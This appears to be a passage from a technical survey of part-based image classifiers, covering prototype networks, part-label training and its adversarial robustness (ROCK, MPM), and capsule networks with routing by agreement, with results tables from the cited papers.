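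In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much an image patch's surroundings can affect its match to a prototype. For each test photograph in CUB, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower that similarity. The similarity would stay the same if it depended only on the pixels inside the box.

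They applied the test to ProtoPNet and three related networks. TesNet measures similarity by projecting patch vectors onto the prototypes, ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In the table, "box shift" is 100 × (1 − IoU) for the boxes before and after the change, and "similarity lost" is the average percentage fall in similarity. All four networks used ResNet-34.

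| Network | Box shift | Similarity lost (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
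| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

ProtoPNet's similarity fell by nearly a quarter, and on average 13.5 more prototypes from the wrong species ranked above the one that had matched best. With a VGG16 backbone, similarity fell by only 7.0%, probably because VGG16 has smaller receptive fields than ResNet-34.

The researchers deliberately chose the worst alterations they could find, so the test shows that the surroundings can change a match, but not how much they contribute in an unaltered photograph.

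The repair covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. It also passes each photograph through the network a second time, with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region removed, and adds the loss ‖s − s̄‖, where s and s̄ are the grids of similarities from the two passes. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%.

For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the loss of similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The best version of TesNet also used only the rectangles. The repair hardly helped ProtoPool. Only the team that proposed the repair has reported these results.

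### Whether a prototype stays on one body part

Chen and colleagues report that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the feet of a gull. Some prototypes matched background, but their closest patches usually came from several species, so a program could find and remove these prototypes. Chen and colleagues did not measure the prototypes' overlap with labelled parts, partly because Broden, the collection used for Network Dissection, may lack the features that distinguish bird species.

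The marked points in CUB can also be used to measure a prototype's purity, the share of its strongest patches that contain its most frequent body part. If six of ten patches contain a head and the other four a wing, purity is 0.6. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists average purities for several networks with a ResNet-50 backbone, including 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.35 for ProtoPool and only 0.13 for ProtoTree. The average ProtoPNet prototype therefore shows its most frequent part in fewer than half of its strongest patches. Accuracy is a poor guide to purity, since ProtoPool has the highest accuracy in the same table, 85.5%.

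Like the displays of a filter's nine strongest responses, purity also takes no account of the heads that a prototype misses.

No measure has become standard. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures, 13 of them new. Besides birds and cars, they used animal photographs divided so that the backgrounds differed between training and testing. This tests whether the prototypes match the animal rather than its background, since a prototype for grass is of little use if the test animals stand on snow. They also evaluated ProtoPNet with and without its background prototypes.

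### Aligned patches in PIP-Net

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known attempt to make prototypes more consistent. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains that each filter in PIP-Net's last convolutional layer serves as a prototype. The network has no separate layer of prototype vectors.

At every position, a softmax converts the filters' responses into shares that add up to 1. Responses of 4, 1 and 1 become 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so the patch is assigned almost entirely to one prototype. For each prototype k, the network keeps sₖ, its highest share anywhere in the image. In the notation of *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), the score for class c is Σ wₖsₖ, where the weights for that class cannot be negative. A prototype can therefore raise a species' score but never directly lower it. Species also share prototypes, so a version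 with a ConvNeXt backbone needs at most 768, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000.

During pretraining, the network receives two altered copies of the same photograph, and the alignment loss is lower when it assigns corresponding patches to the same prototype. Another loss term discourages it from assigning every patch to a single prototype. *Birds look like cars* (2025) gives the combined loss as λ_C·L_C + λ_A·L_A + λ_U·L_U, where the terms cover classification, alignment and the use of many prototypes.

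PIP-Net's developers report an average purity of 0.63 with ResNet-50 and 0.92 with ConvNeXt. This increase of 0.29 from changing the backbone is larger than the 0.19 difference between ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with ResNet-50, so the training rule accounts for only part of the improvement. The rule also only compares a patch with an altered copy of itself, so it does not train the network to group the heads of two different birds. That grouping depends on the backbone producing similar features for both heads.

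### Asking people to judge and split prototypes

People do not always find the explanations useful. Citing earlier research, Schlinge and colleagues write that confirmation bias and subjective interpretation make it hard for users to guess a network's prediction from its prototypes. They conclude that these networks are not yet reliable enough to assist with decisions. Michalski and colleagues cite HIVE, a framework for testing explanations on people, to support the claim that users often struggle to tell what a prototype means.

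YoursProtoP lets users repair a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two concepts. The user labels some of the patches that activate it most strongly as concept A or concept B. The program then copies the filter, along with its weights in the final layer, and trains the two copies separately. For a patch of concept A, the loss is −log a, where a is the first copy's share of the softmax. For concept B, it is −log b, where b is the second copy's share. The shares add up to at most 1, so raising one tends to lower the other. Training also uses patches that show neither concept, to keep both copies from responding to everything. The program keeps the rest of the network fixed during this training, then briefly retrains the two copies' weights in the final layer.

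In a test on artificial birds, one prototype responded both to red wings with a leg and to legs alone. After the method split this prototype in two, one copy responded to the wing and leg together and the other to the leg alone, so the first copy still covered two parts. On CUB, the method separated heads from wings in a prototype that had mixed them.

A program can also find mixed prototypes by checking whether their strongest matches form separate groups of similar patches. Splitting the ten most mixed prototypes on CUB raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. The purity figures appear to cover only the selected prototypes, so they can't be compared with the averages for whole networks. On the artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

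Michalski and colleagues then recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three collections of photographs. Each participant judged whether ten prototypes that the program had selected as mixed really were mixed. They labelled the patches of those they agreed were mixed, then judged the result of the split.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged to be mixed (%) | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
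| Splits judged to be an improvement (%) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement between participants on the labels (%) | 89 | 87 | 50 |

Participants saw only the worst candidates, so the first row does not describe PIP-Net's prototypes in general. The second row may be somewhat too favorable, because participants judged splits they had just helped make. The study also didn't test whether better prototypes help people predict what the network will do.

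Agreement was low on the pet collection, which consists of 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds. Michalski and colleagues suspect that many of the prototypes for this collection mixed more than two concepts, which the method can separate only by splitting repeatedly. Nobody outside the group has yet reported results for YoursProtoP.

### Larger regions in PCMNet

A patch in a 7 by 7 grid has a fixed size, which may suit an eye but not a wing. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes PCMNet, a network that compares regions of varying size. It takes its part maps from PDiscoNet and computes one vector for each part. A new loss keeps each vector close to a learned centre for its part and keeps the centres of different parts far from each other.

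PCMNet then groups the vectors for each part within each class, so square headlights might form one group and round headlights another. Each group's average is called a "concept", and the network classifies a new image by comparing the image's part vectors with all the concepts. This produced 3,092 concepts for the 196 car models in the car collection.

Alehdaghi and colleagues report these results for birds. The last two columns show how much performance fell when they removed the concept, or the five concepts, that contributed most to the decision.

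| Network | Accuracy (%) | Fall without top concept | Fall without top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 81.5 | 9.4 | 75.5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| ProtoViT (transformer) | 85.3 | 14.2 | 59.0 |
| PCMNet | 85.1 | 54.3 | 89.8 |

Alehdaghi and colleagues treat a larger fall as better because it shows that the listed concepts influenced the decision. But a fall of 54.3 after removing a single concept also means that PCMNet often depends heavily on one piece of evidence. When the researchers covered up to 30% of the image around the most active concept, PCMNet lost accuracy more slowly than ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, with an advantage of 7.2 points at 30%.

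PCMNet also scored better than the other prototype networks on "consistency", but here the word means something different. The measure compares the full list of concept scores between images of the same class and of different classes. It does not check whether a concept stays on the same body part, and the main comparison includes no purity score. PCMNet also adds features from outside the part maps directly to the class score, so the concepts do not account for the whole decision. All of these results come from PCMNet's developers.

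### Prototypes fixed in advance in OPAL

ProtoPNet learns its features and its prototypes at the same time, and each change in one affects the other. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the prototypes before training. Each class has m filters of its own, one for each prototype. As in PIP-Net, the network applies a softmax across the filters at every position and keeps each filter's highest value.

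The network scales the vector of highest values to unit length, giving z. Each class has a fixed target vector a, with 1/√m for its own filters and 0 for the others. The class score is −‖z − a‖, so the predicted class is the one whose target is closest to z. Training has one stage and uses only the ordinary classification loss.

With two classes and two filters per class, highest values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a distance of 0.13 to the first class's target. If the second value drops to 0.1, the distance rises to 0.68. The distance is therefore smaller when the network finds evidence for both prototypes of the class, which encourages it to learn more than the most useful patch.

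The competition stops two prototypes from both getting a high value at the same position, but they could still match neighbouring patches of the same head rather than different parts. Each class also has its own prototypes, so a network that classifies 120 dog breeds cannot use one tail prototype for all of them.

In an August 2026 paper, Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on five image collections, including Stanford Dogs. They report that it is more accurate than ordinary networks with the same backbones, and more accurate than other interpretable networks on most of the collections. They cite qualitative results to support their claim that its prototypes correspond to distinct parts. All of these findings come from OPAL's developers.

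They describe the patch with the highest value as the exact evidence for a prototype's contribution. But as in ProtoPNet, pixels outside the patch can also affect the value, and the test by Sacha and colleagues would measure how much.

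## Networks trained with part labels

A network can be trained directly to find a dog's head, legs and tail by marking these parts in the training photographs, and it can then identify the object from the parts it finds. Each part output corresponds to a named part, which prototypes and discovered part maps cannot guarantee. This method requires a great deal of labelling, and the layers below those outputs may still represent the object much as they would without part labels.

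### What the labels cover and cost

PASCAL-Part covers 20 kinds of object, mostly animals and vehicles. PartImageNet, which He and colleagues published in 2022, covers 158 ImageNet categories. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes part labels for all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest, with 100 photographs for each. It also compares the dataset with the earlier collections, including PACO, which consists mainly of tools. A shorter account of the dataset appeared in 2024.

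| Collection | Object categories | Part categories | Images | Part outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 363,500 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 | 641,400 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 112,000 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | about 3,300 | 100,000 | 406,400 |

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 91,000 photographs for PartImageNet++, or about five minutes per photograph. At that rate, marking all 1.3 million training images would take more than 110,000 hours. The labels for the other 90 categories came from PartImageNet.

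Someone also has to decide which parts to label. The researchers looked up each object in Wikidata, a public database, which divides a hammer into handle, striker and hammerhead. Where the Wikidata entry was unclear, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. Most four-legged animals have labels for the head, body, foot and tail, and the ram also has one for horns. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal is labelled as one part.

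People divide some objects into parts in different ways. PartImageNet labels a car's side mirrors, body and tyres, while PartImageNet++ labels its windows, wheels and five sides. Networks trained on the two datasets therefore learn different car parts.

Existing segmentation programs could not replace the annotators. In the examples that Li, Liu and colleagues show, VLPart gave sensible names only to parts it had been trained on. Another program, SAM, outlined regions without naming them and struggled where no visible edge separated two parts, as on a camel.

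### Segmenting the parts and checking their links

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes ROCK, a system that names an object in five steps. It is based on a psychological theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into components and noting how these fit together.

1. A segmentation network, based on ResNet-50, gives every position in a 28 by 28 grid a probability for each part of each category and for the background. "Dog head" and "cat head" are separate parts.
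2. For each category in turn, the program labels every position with that category's most probable part. It labels the position as background if the background is at least as probable as all of the category's parts together.
3. For each part, the program keeps only the largest connected region and discards the rest as false alarms. If a dog's legs do not touch in the picture, only one of them survives.
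4. The program checks a list of rules written by people. Each rule names two parts that should touch, such as a bird's head and torso. The rule holds if the two regions together form one connected region.
5. The program scores each category from the rules that hold and picks the category with the highest score.

The score for a category is

S = Σ Nᵣ Pᵣ / Σ Nᵣ.

Nᵣ is the number of times the link in rule r occurs in the training photographs, and Pᵣ is the sum of the part probabilities over both regions. The upper sum includes only the rules that hold, and the lower sum includes all the rules for the category.

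Suppose "dog" has two rules, head–torso with N = 900 and torso–tail with N = 300. The head covers 20 positions, the torso 50 and the tail 5, all with a probability of 0.9. Then P is 70 × 0.9 = 63 for the first rule and 55 × 0.9 = 49.5 for the second, and the score is (900 × 63 + 300 × 49.5)/1,200 = 59.6. The score falls to 47.3 if the tail is hidden, and to 12.4 if a gap separates the head from the torso.

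Training uses only the part outlines, and the rules are applied afterwards to check the network's output. But because every part label includes the name of the animal, the segmentation network must already have largely recognised the dog before it can label a dog's head.

### Resistance to altered images

Li, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted a network that is harder to fool with adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause an error. The strength of an attack, ε, is the largest change allowed to any colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

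ROCK was tested on 10 categories from PASCAL-Part and 125 from PartImageNet. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary classifier built on the same modified ResNet-50. On unaltered PASCAL-Part images, ROCK was right 80.7% of the time and the ordinary classifier 80.0%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with ε = 1, ROCK's accuracy fell to 23.3% and the classifier's to 3.9%. Under the same attacks on PartImageNet, with ε = 0.5, ROCK scored 28.7% and the classifier 22.2%.

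These attacks are very weak. An ordinary image file cannot store a change of half a level. With ε = 2, ROCK's accuracy on PASCAL-Part fell to 5.7%, so part labels alone do not make a network safe from attack.

Adversarial training helps far more, and ROCK can be combined with it. With the most elaborate version of this training, ROCK reached 17.3% on PartImageNet at ε = 8, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary classifier on the same backbone. With the simplest version, the difference was much smaller, with ROCK at 11.8% and the ordinary classifier at 10.4%.

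### The step without a gradient

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the score with respect to the image. ROCK's rule check has no useful gradient, because two parts are either linked or not, and a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter that. A standard attack can therefore fail even when an image that would fool the network exists. Many earlier defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack that got around this kind of obstacle.

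Li, Wang and colleagues knew of the problem and designed five attacks on the components of ROCK that have gradients. Four disrupt the segmentation, for example by causing every part to be labeled as background or a bird's parts to be labeled as a cat's. The fifth ignores the rule check and attacks the rest of the score. For each test they reported the attack that did the most damage, and AutoAttack used the gradients of that attack.

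Other attacks on ROCK need no gradient from inside the system. One of these, SPSA, estimates a gradient by making random changes to the image and recording the scores. At ε = 8 it left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy on PASCAL-Part and the ordinary classifier with 10.8%. ROCK's result is weak evidence of robustness because SPSA was a poor attack on it. One of the five special attacks had already cut ROCK's accuracy to 8.6% at ε = 2. RayS, which uses only the predicted category, left ROCK with 22.5% at ε = 4 and the ordinary classifier with 12.2%.

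In the PartImageNet++ paper, Li, Liu and colleagues warn that the non-differentiable step may lead to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness. Xiao Li is also the first author of the ROCK paper. The team did not run new attacks on ROCK, and the scores they give for it match those in the original paper.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested ROCK with pieces removed, which gives some idea of how much those pieces matter. The version without rules only adds up the probabilities, so it has no yes-or-no step. The table shows percentage accuracy under a gradient attack.

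| Network | PASCAL-Part, unaltered | PASCAL-Part, ε = 1 | PartImageNet, unaltered | PartImageNet, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, same backbone | 80.0 | 5.4 | 66.3 | 23.1 |
| Trained on outlines of whole objects | 82.2 | 14.4 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| Trained on part outlines, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 69.8 | 27.9 |
| With rules of equal weight | 81.1 | 27.5 | 66.5 | 30.9 |
| Full ROCK | 80.7 | 28.2 | 66.7 | 31.3 |

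Without the rules, ROCK keeps about three fifths of its advantage over the ordinary classifier on both collections, and the criticism does not apply to that share. But on PASCAL-Part, outlines of whole objects account for much of that share. At ε = 2, the version with parts but no rules scored only 1.7% there, below the 2.8% for whole objects, so the advantage of parts in that case depends entirely on the rules, which are the doubtful step.

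The rules also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three to four points. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the network was trained without the rules.

### A trained classifier in place of the rules

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues avoided the problem in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Their models also segment the parts first, but then pass the part maps to a very small classifier. The two stages train together, and gradients pass through both, so a standard attack can target the whole system.

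Li, Liu and colleagues sorted PartImageNet photographs into 11 broad groups. They reported that their model correctly classified 85.6% of unaltered images and 39.4% of images altered at ε = 8. The 39.4% is much higher than ROCK's 17.3%, but distinguishing 11 groups is far easier than distinguishing ROCK's 125 categories.

*EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) describes EXPLANet, which also replaces fixed rules with a small trained classifier. EXPLANet is designed for explanation, and its main tests measure accuracy and agreement with experts. It identifies a building's style from a photograph of its façade. The dataset has 1,092 photographs covering four styles, with 14 types of elements marked, such as horseshoe arches and broken pediments.

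A detector finds the elements and adds up its confidence for each type. For example, two rounded arches found with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give "rounded arch" a total of 1.5. The classifier receives only the 14 totals, not the elements' positions.

EXPLANet classified the style correctly in 86.8% of test photographs with one detector and 90.4% with another, compared with 84.9% for an ordinary ResNet-101. The test set has only about 220 photographs, so the better version classified about 12 more correctly than ResNet-101 did.

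Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a rule-based version, which counted how many of the same detected elements art historians consider typical of each style. It scored 54.8% with no training. Rounded arches, portholes and lintelled doorways are typical of both Renaissance and Baroque, so a façade with only these elements produces a tie between the two styles. The trained classifier can learn how much each element counts, which a list of typical parts does not specify.

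A trained classifier may also use the parts in ways an expert would reject. To discourage this, the researchers compared each element's contribution to each style's score with the experts' list. Suppose a flat arch adds 0.2 to the Renaissance score of a Renaissance building, although the experts list flat arches only under Hispanic-Muslim. If this is the worst mismatch, one version of the method multiplies the detector's loss for that photograph by 1.2. That version reduced the average mismatch from 0.93 to 0.55 and left accuracy about the same. Two versions with steeper penalties raised accuracy slightly but made the mismatch worse.

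### Part labels that disappear after training

Li, Liu and colleagues propose MPM, a training method that uses part labels but adds no part stage to the finished network. A ResNet-50 classifies the image as usual. During training, small extra layers predict the part outlines from the outputs of its last three blocks, on grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. The total loss is L_cls + λL_seg, where the first term is for the category, the second is for the outlines and λ is 1. After training, the researchers discard the extra layers, leaving an ordinary classifier with no yes-or-no step and no extra computation.

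Only 100,000 of the training photographs have hand-made part labels, so a segmentation network learned from those and labelled the rest. When trained with the hand-made labels alone, MPM did worse than a network trained without part labels, perhaps because it overfitted.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after adversarial training. The "two-stage" network follows the design of Sitawarin and colleagues.

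| Network | Unaltered | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| Two-stage | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| MPM, part labels on the last block | 67.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 |
| MPM, last two blocks | 67.6 | 37.1 | 11.7 |
| MPM, last three blocks | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |

The full method gains about one point over the ordinary network. The gain is larger for attacks that limit the total change instead of the change to each colour value, and the average across four types of attack rises from 19.3% to 20.8%. The researchers estimate the sampling error of such averages at less than half a point, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small given the 8,000 hours of labelling.

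The gain in robustness also depends on the network's design. With part labels on only one or two blocks, the network was less robust than the ordinary network. The same was true of a three-block version without the connections that pass information from later blocks to the part layers of earlier ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues also report that MPM beats ROCK on the 125 PartImageNet categories, with 70.0% against 54.5% on unaltered images and 18.9% against 17.3% at ε = 8. They caution that the two systems had different training data. MPM was trained on all of ImageNet, which could explain its entire lead.

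### Using the object to find the part

All these systems are presented as going from parts to the whole, but the whole object can also help a network find its parts. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, who also counted part detectors in AlexNet, built a part detector that uses information about the object (*Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, 2018). A dark round patch could be many things, but it is probably a wheel if it is on a car and certainly not one if it is on a dog.

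One part-detection method extends a standard detector that judges each candidate region by its own appearance. For each region, the method finds the most confidently recognised object that contains at least 90% of it, and gives the part classifier information about that object's category and appearance. This helps indicate which parts to expect, since a car seen from the side, for instance, should have wheels but no visible licence plate.

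A further module, OffsetNet, predicts where the parts should be from the appearance of the object alone. It can suggest up to three places for a car's wheels, each with a score for whether a wheel is present there. A candidate region then gets a location score of

IoU × presence score × object score,

taking the highest value over all the suggested places. A region that overlaps a suggested place with an IoU of 0.7, where the presence score is 0.9 and the car's own score is 0.95, gets 0.60. The appearance of the region itself plays no role in this score, though the system combines it with one that does use appearance.

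Adding all this information about the object raised the average AP across the 105 parts of PASCAL-Part by 5 points. In PartImageNet++, Li, Liu and colleagues gave their segmentation network the category of each photograph so that it could rule out parts of other objects, such as a radio's buttons in a photograph of a cat. Its AP also rose, from 37.2 to 40.7.

A network that correctly marks a dog's tail may have found it partly by recognising the dog and its pose. In that case, the label "tail" is not independent evidence for "dog", and an explanation that lists the tail as a reason for recognising the dog may partly reverse cause and effect.

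### A changed backbone or only a readable stage

Part labels cannot change a backbone that stays fixed while they train a module on top of it, but none of these systems works quite that way. ROCK's network learns from scratch on part outlines. EXPLANet's detector trains first on the marked elements. In the version with the better results, the researchers then freeze the detector while the classifier learns, so the part labels alter the detector's features but the labels for architectural style do not.

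ROCK behaves differently from an ordinary classifier on mixed images like the cat with elephant skin that Geirhos and colleagues used. When it had to choose between "person" and "dog" for images of people repainted with dog texture, it answered "person" 45.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its features may therefore carry more information about shape. But training on any kind of outline could have this effect, and the rules might also contribute.

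MPM gives cleaner evidence because its part layers are removed before testing, so any difference in accuracy must come from the weights of the backbone and its ordinary final layer. Part labels therefore change the representation, but they improve classification accuracy by only about one percentage point. Some of the benefit again comes from outlining the object at all. Averaged over three types of attack, accuracy was 21.6% without outlines, 22.3% with outlines of whole objects and 23.2% with outlines of parts.

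The extra layers in MPM are small, so the backbone must make the part outlines fairly easy to read out. The read-out claim therefore holds for MPM, because the network was trained to outline parts. Li, Liu and colleagues did not score single filters against the parts, so it is unknown whether MPM has more filters for heads or tails than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The names of the parts may not matter much for robustness either. Li, Wang and colleagues used a program to divide objects into regions without part labels. The program failed on many categories, including several kinds of snake, where the regions were not on the animal. The researchers therefore kept only the 45 categories with reasonable results. The regions had no clear names, and the rules came from counting which ones usually touched. At ε = 0.5, ROCK scored 35.0% with these regions and 37.6% with human part labels, while the ordinary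 classifier on the same backbone scored 30.0%. On unaltered images, ROCK scored about eight points lower with the unnamed regions than with the human labels.

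## Networks that represent how parts are arranged

A network can detect a dog's face, legs and tail without determining whether they belong to the same dog. The face might belong to one dog and the tail to another. To rule this out, the network has to represent each part's position, size and orientation, and then check whether they fit a single animal. Ordinary classifiers often label objects correctly without such a check, which is why rearranging the parts affects their accuracy so little.

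Researchers have tried two ways to make networks check how parts are arranged. Capsule networks predict the pose of the whole object from each part and look for predictions that agree. Compositional models learn where parts usually lie relative to one another, so that visible parts can make up for hidden ones.

### The objection to pooling

Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the AlexNet paper but has since criticised max pooling, which AlexNet uses. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) call it a "very primitive form of routing". Max pooling passes the largest value in each window to the next layer, but not that value's position in the window.

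They also object to the way convolutional networks handle changes of viewpoint. A filter that detects an upright dog's head works anywhere in the picture, but may miss one that is tilted or much larger. To cover ten angles, ten sizes and ten degrees of stretching, a network might need 1,000 versions of the filter, and each further kind of change multiplies that number. The alternative is to collect training photographs that cover all these combinations.

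Sabour and colleagues propose keeping each part's pose and calculating with it. If a dog stands side-on and faces left, the centre of its body might be 30 pixels to the right of its head. If we rotate the photograph a quarter turn clockwise, the centre is 30 pixels below the head. The relation between head and body has not changed, so one fixed matrix can convert the head's pose into the body's pose in both photographs.

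### Routing by agreement

A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that a particular part or object is present. Its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

Let uᵢ be the output of capsule i in one layer and vⱼ the output of capsule j in the layer above. Routing by agreement decides how much each lower capsule contributes to each higher one:

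1. Each lower capsule predicts the output of every higher capsule: ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. Training sets the matrix Wᵢⱼ, which should capture the relation between the part and the whole.
2. Each lower capsule divides its output among the higher capsules. The shares are cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ)/Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). Every bᵢⱼ starts at 0, so the shares start out equal.
3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûⱼ|ᵢ.
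4. A "squashing" function shortens the sum to a length below 1 and keeps its direction: vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖²/(1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) · sⱼ/‖sⱼ‖.
5. Each bᵢⱼ rises by ûⱼ|ᵢ · vⱼ, which is large when the prediction points the same way as the result. The procedure then returns to step 2, usually for three rounds in all.

Suppose a face capsule and a tail capsule can each contribute to "dog" or "cat", and two numbers describe a pose. Both capsules predict the pose (2, 0) for "dog", but they predict opposite poses for "cat", with (2, 0) from the face and (−2, 0) from the tail.

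| Round | Share each part sends to "dog" | Length of "dog" | Length of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

In the first round, the dog's sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which squashing reduces to 4/5 = 0.8. The cat's predictions cancel out. Each bᵢⱼ for "dog" then rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so both parts send more of their output to "dog".

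If the face and tail came from two different animals, their predictions for "dog" might be opposite as well. Both sums would then be zero, and the network would detect a face and a tail but not a dog.

A milder disagreement has much less effect. If the two predictions for "dog" are at right angles, (2, 0) and (0, 2), while those for "cat" remain opposite, the dog capsule still reaches 0.86 after three rounds. Routing compares the wholes, so one that fits the parts poorly can still score highly if the others fit worse.

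### Results on digits and photographs

Sabour and colleagues' network, CapsNet, has an ordinary convolutional layer followed by two layers of capsules. Each of the 1,152 capsules in the lower layer outputs a vector of eight numbers. The upper layer has ten capsules, one for each digit, and each outputs a vector of 16 numbers. Training pushes the length of the correct digit's vector above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A small added network is also trained to redraw the image from the correct capsule's 16 numbers, which encourages the capsule to keep information about the digit's shape.

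CapsNet had these error rates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on pairs of overlapping MNIST digits. The boxes around the two digits in a pair overlapped by 80% on average.

| Network | Single digits (% wrong) | Overlapping digits (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.39 | 8.1 |
| CapsNet, one round of routing | 0.29 | 7.5 |
| CapsNet, three rounds of routing | 0.25 | 5.2 |

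With one round of routing, every lower capsule divides its output equally, so agreement plays no role. One round already gives most of the gain on single digits, but most of the gain on overlapping digits comes from later rounds. This fits the purpose of routing, since separating overlapping digits requires grouping the strokes that belong together.

CapsNet was also more accurate on distorted digits. The researchers trained it and an ordinary network on undistorted digits, then tested both on affNIST, a set of digits that are slightly rotated, stretched or resized. CapsNet classified 79% correctly and the ordinary network 66%.

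Changing one of a digit capsule's 16 numbers and redrawing the image shows what that number represents. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled a single part, such as the loop of a 6 or the length of its upper stroke. The capsule for a whole digit therefore carries some information about the digit's parts, but nobody checked whether any lower capsule detected loops or strokes.

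CapsNets did less well on photographs. Seven of them combined had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The first convolutional networks tried on it did about as well. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network is meant to account for everything in the picture. Their design also assumes that no two objects of the same type occupy the same place, which could easily be untrue of two dogs playing together.

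### Testing whether capsules form a tree

If routing works as intended, the active capsules and the strongest links between them form a parse tree for each image, with parts at the bottom and whole objects at the top. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues looked for such trees in 121 versions of CapsNet with up to eight layers of routing, 81 trained on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10 (*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, 2023).

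Their main digit network had four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten. They first tested whether a capsule sends its output to different wholes in different images, as a wheel capsule should when one picture shows a car and the next a bicycle. For each capsule, they measured how much the share of output sent to each target varied over the images. They compared this with an ideal capsule that sends all its output to one target in each image and uses all n targets equally often. That ideal capsule's shares have a standard deviation of √((1 − 1/n)/n).

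Multiplying the average ratio by n gives a score that they interpret as the expected number of targets. The scores were 1.7 and 1.8 in the two middle stages of routing, whereas a capsule that switched evenly between two of seven targets would score 2.9. The routes therefore varied somewhat, but less than if each capsule had switched evenly between two wholes. Only the last stage, where the category labels act directly, was clearly more varied, with a score of 3.8 for ten targets.

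The second test changed the viewpoint. When a digit is rotated or stretched, a capsule's direction should change but its length should not, because the part is still present. In every version tested this way, including the original CapsNet, the lengths matched those for the undistorted digit less well as the distortion grew.

They also found that all 16 capsules in the lowest layer were active for every image, although a capsule for loops, for example, should be inactive when the digit is a 1. Higher up, many capsules were dead, meaning that they hardly responded to any image. Dead capsules made up 63% of the fourth layer and, in one deeper network, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer.

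Dead capsules do not recover because their gradients are too small. The gradient for a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the output is proportional to those weights. Once the output and the weights are both close to zero, training hardly changes either. The final capsules avoid this problem because the loss acts on them directly.

Adding layers should allow a richer tree, but it made the networks less accurate. These are the accuracies of the best network at each depth:

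| Layers of routing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| affNIST (%) | 88 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 (%) | 78 | 79 | 77 | 69 | 49 | 43 |

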